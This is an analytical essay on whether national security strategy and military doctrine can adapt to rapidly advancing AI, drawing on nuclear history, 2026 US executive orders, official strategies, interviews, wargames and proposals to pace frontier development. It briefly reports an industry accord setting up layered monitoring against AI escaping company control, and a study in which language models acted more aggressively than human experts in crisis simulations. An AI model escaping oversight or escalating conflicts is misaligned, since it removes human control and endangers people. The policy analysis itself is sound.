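Robert Jervis worked out the consequences of Brodie's idea in *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989). Once each superpower could retaliate after any first strike, extra warheads made very little difference, because a state with 10,000 was as unable to protect its cities as one with 2,000. His argument implied that rivals in that position would avoid war with each other, stop competing for superiority and worry less about distant territory, but only some of this happened.

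| What secure retaliation should have brought | What happened |
|---|---|
| No war between the superpowers | They did not go to war |
| Fewer crises | Several dangerous ones up to 1962, and fewer afterwards |
| An end to the contest for superiority | The world's stockpile reached about 70,000 warheads in 1986, and both sides kept improving missiles that could destroy silos |
| Less interest in distant territory | Both sides fought or paid for wars in Asia, Africa and Latin America into the 1980s |

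Jervis thought the contest continued because leaders still treated nuclear weapons as larger versions of older ones. Two books published in 2020 argue instead that the leaders understood their situation quite well.

In *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution*, Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue that a nuclear stalemate is harder to reach and easier to lose than Jervis supposed. Leaders could not be sure how much retaliation would be enough to deter, and they worried that better sensors and more accurate missiles would expose their forces. NATO also planned to use nuclear weapons first if Soviet tanks broke through in Germany, which required much more than the ability to retaliate.

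Brendan Rittenhouse Green's *The Revolution that Failed* adds domestic politics to the explanation. American officials in the 1970s thought the nuclear balance could still shift, but doubted that Congress would pay for many more missiles. They therefore had a reason to accept the 1972 agreement, which capped the number of missile launchers but left both sides free to improve accuracy and put several warheads on each missile. On this account, arms control moved the competition into areas where American industry was stronger. A limit on AI chips could likewise move competition into algorithms, where one side may have an advantage.

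The two explanations have opposite implications for AI. If Jervis is right, governments can keep an obsolete view for forty years at enormous expense, and they may do so again. If Green, Lieber and Press are right, the radical forecast was partly wrong, and officials who discounted it were sensible. The newer books better explain why the competition continued, because they show that officials had specific doubts about the stalemate. But they do not show that the competition was worth its cost or that the world was safe during it.

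AI also differs from nuclear weapons in ways that make this case a weaker guide. Everyone could see photographs of Hiroshima, but officials must judge largely from forecasts whether AI will bring radical change. Governments could limit their bombs without giving up consumer goods, whereas limiting AI may mean giving up growth and medicines. Nuclear weapons also left factories, tax systems and armies much as they were. The survival of the old goals after 1945 is therefore only weak evidence that they would survive a technology that might change how states produce things and whom their rulers depend on.

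The nuclear powers also had time to learn. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, eighteen years after Hiroshima and only after the Cuban missile crisis had frightened them. If AI brought a comparable change in three years, governments might have one such crisis to learn from, or none, before they had made the important decisions.

### Who changes military doctrine

Political scientists disagree about what makes an armed force abandon its doctrine. Barry Posen's *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984) compared Britain, France and Germany between the world wars. He concluded that armed services left to themselves tend to refine what they already do, because a new doctrine threatens budgets and careers. In his account, doctrine changes when civilian leaders who fear defeat step in, often with help from an unconventional officer.

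His best example is British air defence. The leaders of the Royal Air Force preferred bombers, but in December 1937 Thomas Inskip, the minister for coordinating defence, pressed the government to put fighters first, partly because they were cheaper. In the summer of 1940 those fighters, guided by radar, held off the German air force.

Stephen Peter Rosen gives civilians much less credit in *Winning the Next War* (1991). He argues that a minister can order a new way of fighting but cannot make officers good at it. In peacetime, innovation succeeds when respected senior officers create a career path for younger ones who practise the new methods. Admiral William Moffett took charge of American naval aviation in 1921, and a 1926 law reserved command of aircraft carriers for aviators. A young officer could then choose to fly and still hope to become an admiral. Rosen also argues that British airmen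 had worked on air defence since the First World War, so ministers sped up work already under way.

Rosen's mechanism is too slow for the radical case. Moffett's changes took about twenty years to produce the navy that fought in the Pacific, and an officer commissioned today will usually need more than twenty to become a general. The US Army tried a shortcut in June 2025 by making four technology executives lieutenant colonels in the reserve. They can give advice, but their appointments don't create a career path to senior rank that would attract ambitious captains.

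Civilian intervention can work within a few years, as it did in the two and a half years between Inskip's recommendation and the Battle of Britain. But engineers had demonstrated radar in early 1935, and prototypes of both main fighters had flown by the spring of 1936, so Inskip was choosing between options that other people had already developed. This supports Drexler's advice to prepare plans for verified defence before leaders want them, because frightened ministers will choose from the plans that already exist.

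American policy in the early summer of 2026 is a disappointing example of this mechanism. Anthropic's Mythos and similar models had proved alarmingly good at finding flaws in software, and the White House drafted an executive order in response. On 21 May President Trump called off the signing, saying he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" over China, according to *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026). He signed a narrower order on 2 June. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reported that it does not compel companies to share information about their latest models.

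Transformer's *Trump’s AI executive order was inevitable* compares the order's earlier and final versions. A 90-day period was cut to 30, the stated concern changed from safety to cybersecurity, and the final text added a clause ruling out any mandatory requirement before release. Transformer concludes that the models' abilities mattered more than anything their defenders in Washington could do. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* instead emphasizes the influence of technology executives and a struggle between agencies over who would lead the work. These accounts can both be true, since the models' abilities may have forced the president to act while lobbying limited what he did.

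The episode complicates Posen's theory that fear of defeat pushes civilians towards change, because here the fear of losing to China was a reason to change as little as possible. Senator Ted Cruz, quoted in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing prior to frontier*, asked Congress to address catastrophic risk "without ceding ground to China". A government that fears its rival more than it fears the technology will intervene to speed up the technology's development.

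### The five assumptions in official texts

Official strategies are compromises between departments, and officials write them partly for allies, rivals and legislators. They are still good evidence of which assumptions a government can state without arguing for them.

All five assumptions of the familiar picture appear in three government texts. The fullest American one is the White House's *National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (2026), published in August. The second is the White House's fact sheet on the June cybersecurity order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The third, the British government's *Strategic Defence Review* (2025), is a useful European comparison because it turns general hopes for AI into orders and dates.

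| Assumption | Passage or plan | Text |
|---|---|---|
| National shares matter most | A United States that "continues to dominate globally" | American fact sheet, June |
| AI multiplies existing military functions | An army ten times more lethal, with help from AI and drones | British review |
| Governments can estimate rivals' strength years ahead | Up to 12 new attack submarines, starting in the late 2030s | British review |
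| Nuclear retaliation stays secure | "survivable and credible nuclear deterrent forces" | American strategy, August |
| States' goals stay fixed | To "remain the world's most scientifically and technologically advanced and innovative country" | American strategy, August |

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* contains perhaps the shortest statement of the familiar picture: advanced AI will "make our Nation stronger, but also introduce new national security considerations".

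In the August strategy, the White House concedes that for some fast-moving technologies "there remains significant uncertainty about the implications for national security and timelines". This departs from the belief that planners can see years ahead. But the strategy's remedy is faster innovation and procurement, which would help a government that had picked the wrong weapons but not one that had picked the wrong goals.

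The passage on nuclear forces is also less conservative than it looks. The White House wants to prevent any adversary from seriously harming America "without first challenging our superior military on the battlefield". Nuclear missiles took that protection away. In the same strategy, the White House calls for American submarines that can survive, superiority in hunting other countries' submarines, and the Golden Dome missile shield. It therefore hopes to protect its own ability to retaliate while weakening everyone else's. If Russia and China adopted the same strategy for themselves, at most one of the three countries could succeed.

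The strategy gives AI a smaller place than the radical case would suggest. It lists "AI and autonomy" as one of 14 critical technology areas, alongside directed energy and semiconductors, although AI might speed up work in all the others. The Chinese magazine 环球杂志 (*Globe*) noted in September that the previous list, from 2024, had 18 areas, and that the White House had removed fields that were already commercial and mattered less for security. Tom's Hardware's *White House cuts data centers, batteries, and AR* reported that data centres were among those removed. That need not mean the White House is indifferent to them, since private companies are building them anyway.

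Some American programmes would help bring about the radical case if they succeeded. More than 15 federal agencies have committed over $5 billion to the Genesis Mission, which applies AI to scientific research. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, defended it to Congress in July by saying that America "no longer stands alone as an industrial and scientific superpower", according to *US pushes AI science race against China* (2026). He appealed to rivalry between nations, a justification that officials in the 1960s would have recognised, even though the programme might make every existing weapons plan obsolete.

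The Pentagon's January 2026 *National Defense Strategy* prioritizes defending the homeland, deterring China, getting allies to carry more of the burden and rebuilding the arms industry. *Pentagon update on National Defense Strategy cites progress, omits key threats* (Tucker, 2026) reports that an update sent to Congress in September played down depleted arsenals. A department short of missiles for the wars it already expects has an understandable reason to put off thinking about unfamiliar kinds of war.

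China's main documents use bolder language, but their goals are just as familiar. The 2019 defence white paper states that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon", which goes further than treating AI as a better tool for existing forces. Yet the missions it sets for the armed forces are traditional, including opposing Taiwanese independence and protecting maritime claims. It also commits China to keeping its nuclear forces at the minimum that security requires. The Pentagon estimates that China has since roughly tripled its warheads, perhaps because its leaders are less sure than they were that a small force could retaliate.

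The "AI Plus" plan that China's State Council issued in August 2025 sets targets for new intelligent devices and AI agents to reach more than 70 per cent penetration by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. This is close to Jeffrey Ding's advice to spread a technology widely, and its timetable assumes change at a speed that ministries can plan for.

American officials deal with dangerous AI mostly in a separate set of documents. On 29 September, Trump ordered agencies to call AI "super intelligence" and signed a voluntary safety accord with six technology executives. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the executives as leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The accord provides for four layers of control: monitoring during training and deployment, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an independent outside auditor, and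 a board committee. It creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding.

The accord deals with AI that escapes a company's control, a possibility the five assumptions leave out. But it treats this as a corporate management problem and does not change strategy between states. Three days later, The Star published *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026), although he and Xi agreed on some limited guardrails in November. Trump can also voice concern about AI without changing policy. Giella reported that on 4 December he said of the technology, "Sometimes it might be too super", and that people had to be a little careful with it.

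### What security leaders say in interviews

For their paper on AI and international security, Pruet and colleagues at OpenAI interviewed 18 people, among them a former national security adviser, the head of RAND and the director of Los Alamos National Laboratory. One interviewee, whom the paper does not name, said of the problem, "We don't have an information gap, we have a visceral belief gap."

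Governments may keep the familiar picture partly because officials can accept an argument about AI without believing it enough to act on it. An official can find no fault in a briefing on automated research and still approve a forty-year submarine programme. More briefings would not help. The interviewees suggested letting decision-makers use the technology, experiment with it and train with it for their own purposes.

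Another explanation is confusion. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who ran the Pentagon's AI centre, said that leaders hear both that AI will end the human race and that it cannot add four-digit numbers. Nobody Pruet and colleagues spoke to was confident that they could predict the future or that they knew the best course. Pruet and colleagues conclude that this doubt may have produced a "period of false stability", in which governments leave things alone because costly changes seem premature. They also note that much of the debate about timing is now over whether hypercapable AI is two years away or ten, and that security institutions change too slowly for either.

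These interviews are good evidence of how experienced people describe the obstacles they met, but they cannot show how common those views are. Pruet and colleagues don't say how they chose their subjects or how many agreed with each view. Eleven of the 18 are described as former officials, who are freer to criticise but no longer approve budgets. One of the 18 is OpenAI's own chief economist. The conclusion that governments need closer collaboration with AI laboratories also suits the company that published it, though it may still be right.

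The phrase "belief gap" also presupposes that the belief is true. A general who has heard many confident briefings about revolutionary weapons, and seen most of those weapons disappoint, may have a well-founded instinct to doubt it. Interviews cannot show whether that doubt comes from a failure of imagination or from good judgement.

### Games with human players

Wargames let officials experience a situation that has not happened yet. Thomas Schelling, who helped design crisis games in the Cold War, observed that nobody can list the things that would never occur to them. An opponent in a game can think of some of those things.

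In the game *Intelligence Rising*, teams play governments and AI companies. They choose policies and research, keeping some of their actions secret, while facilitators decide how the technology develops. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions over four years. Players often fell into a race that made everyone less safe. They also reached international agreements, which then came under strain. Companies' interests diverged from those of their governments, and weak cybersecurity or a sudden crisis could change the course of a game. Good outcomes almost always required cooperation between players who had strong reasons to compete.

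This is suggestive, but it rests on what facilitators noticed and remembered. The designers also built competition and dangerous technology into the rules, so players were likely to encounter both. The players' negotiations may be more informative, since the rules did not require them.

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020) describes a RAND wargame set in a nearer future, in which armed forces in East Asia made wide use of AI and autonomous weapons. Players signalled resolve by changing how much autonomy their machines had, much as a government might once have put bombers on alert. The speed of the machines then led to escalation that nobody had intended. A single game shows that this can happen, but not how often it would.

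*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared the decisions of 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China with those of language models playing the same teams. The experts and models agreed on many choices, but the models could be more aggressive and reacted more to changes in the scenario. Governments that use models to stand in for busy officials could therefore be misled about how a crisis would go.

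In one well-known case, a war game may have changed the minds of people in power. In 1983 the Pentagon ran an exercise called Proud Prophet, which used real war plans and included the defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. In the game, limited nuclear strikes meant to make the Soviet side back down led to a general war with about half a billion dead. The strategist Paul Bracken, who took part, writes in *The Second Nuclear Age* (2012) that ideas about limited nuclear war lost favour in Washington afterwards. His is the main account of that influence, and other frightening events in 1983 may also have contributed. Still, the case suggests that a game's influence depends more on who plays than on how many do, and the published games on advanced AI have mostly lacked serving leaders.

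### When the familiar picture is a reasonable choice

An armed force can also believe a radical forecast too soon. In 1957 the US Army began to reorganise each of its divisions into five small, widely spaced battle groups so that it could survive on a nuclear battlefield. These "pentomic" divisions were awkward to command and poorly suited to conventional wars, the kind the Army went on to fight, and it gave up the design within a few years.

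AI forecasts are no more certain now than they were in the 1950s, and a government that reorganised for a hypercapable world might be left with forces unfit for the present one. A state that slowed its research or shifted its budget to defences might also end up weaker than a rival that did neither. Defence plans have to be tolerable in many futures, because a ministry cannot start again every time the experts change their minds.

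These are good reasons for keeping most of the present forces, but they don't justify having no alternative ready. Suppose a government can keep its present plans, reorganise at once, or keep its forces and also pay for studies, prototypes and exercises. The losses below are invented.

| Choice | Loss if the familiar picture holds | Loss if the radical case comes true |
|---|---|---|
| Keep present plans | 0 | 100 |
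| Keep the forces and prepare alternatives | 2 | 40 |
| Reorganise now | 30 | 10 |

On average, preparing alternatives costs less than keeping present plans if the radical case has more than about a 3 per cent chance of coming true. Reorganising at once becomes the best choice only if that chance exceeds 48 per cent. So even a minister who thinks Drexler is probably wrong should pay for the studies.

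The result depends on having time to use what the studies produce. If the change came so fast that the prepared alternatives reduced the loss only from 100 to 90, preparing them would be the best choice only at probabilities between 17 and 26 per cent, a narrower range than under slower change. Above 26 per cent, reorganising would be better.

Drexler explains the lack of preparation by distinguishing realistic scenarios from credible ones. A scenario is realistic if it fits where the technology is going, and credible if today's audience will believe it. Advisers who want to be consulted again will describe credible scenarios. If AI keeps advancing quickly, all of those scenarios may be unrealistic, and officials will prepare for conditions that won't occur.

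The distinction between the credible and the realistic describes a real pressure on advisers, and the interviews support it. But anyone with an unpopular forecast can use it. Believers in flying cars or cheap fusion could also say that their audience was confusing the two, and Drexler himself once expected molecular assemblers by now. An audience's disbelief is not evidence for or against a forecast. Forecasters can help by naming observations that would make their forecast more or less likely, so that officials can make plans that depend on whether certain things happen, without having to believe the forecast first.

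### Proposals to slow the pace

Some people at the AI companies want to give governments more time. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September, and Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed that call.

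In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei outlined a law for the leading laboratories. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. A laboratory would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. The plan goes well beyond the September accord, which Amodei also signed, because a company could not withdraw from the law when a competitor pulled ahead.

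The proposal rejects one part of the familiar picture, the expectation that AI will improve at a pace institutions can follow, and would use law to hold AI to such a pace. It does not require governments to change what they want from one another. That probably makes it easier to accept than Drexler's late pivot, but it also leaves the rivalry between states unchanged.

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The charge is that established companies want rules that newcomers could not afford to meet. Resident evaluators and long assessments would burden a small company more than one with Anthropic's revenue, though a law could exempt developers whose models are far behind the frontier. The proposer's motive also does not affect whether 60 days of testing would catch a dangerous model.

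A harder objection is that waiting would shrink the American lead over China. Suppose the best American models are six months ahead, and each new generation has to wait 60 to 90 days while Chinese developers do not wait. The lead would be gone after two or three generations. It would last longer to the extent that Chinese developers advance by copying American models, because they would have less to copy. But if they have automated their own research, the lead could disappear sooner, since each month of uninterrupted work would produce more progress than the last. Export controls on chips, which Amodei has long supported, could make up some of the lost time, but they would also give Beijing another reason to regard a safety measure as part of the competition.
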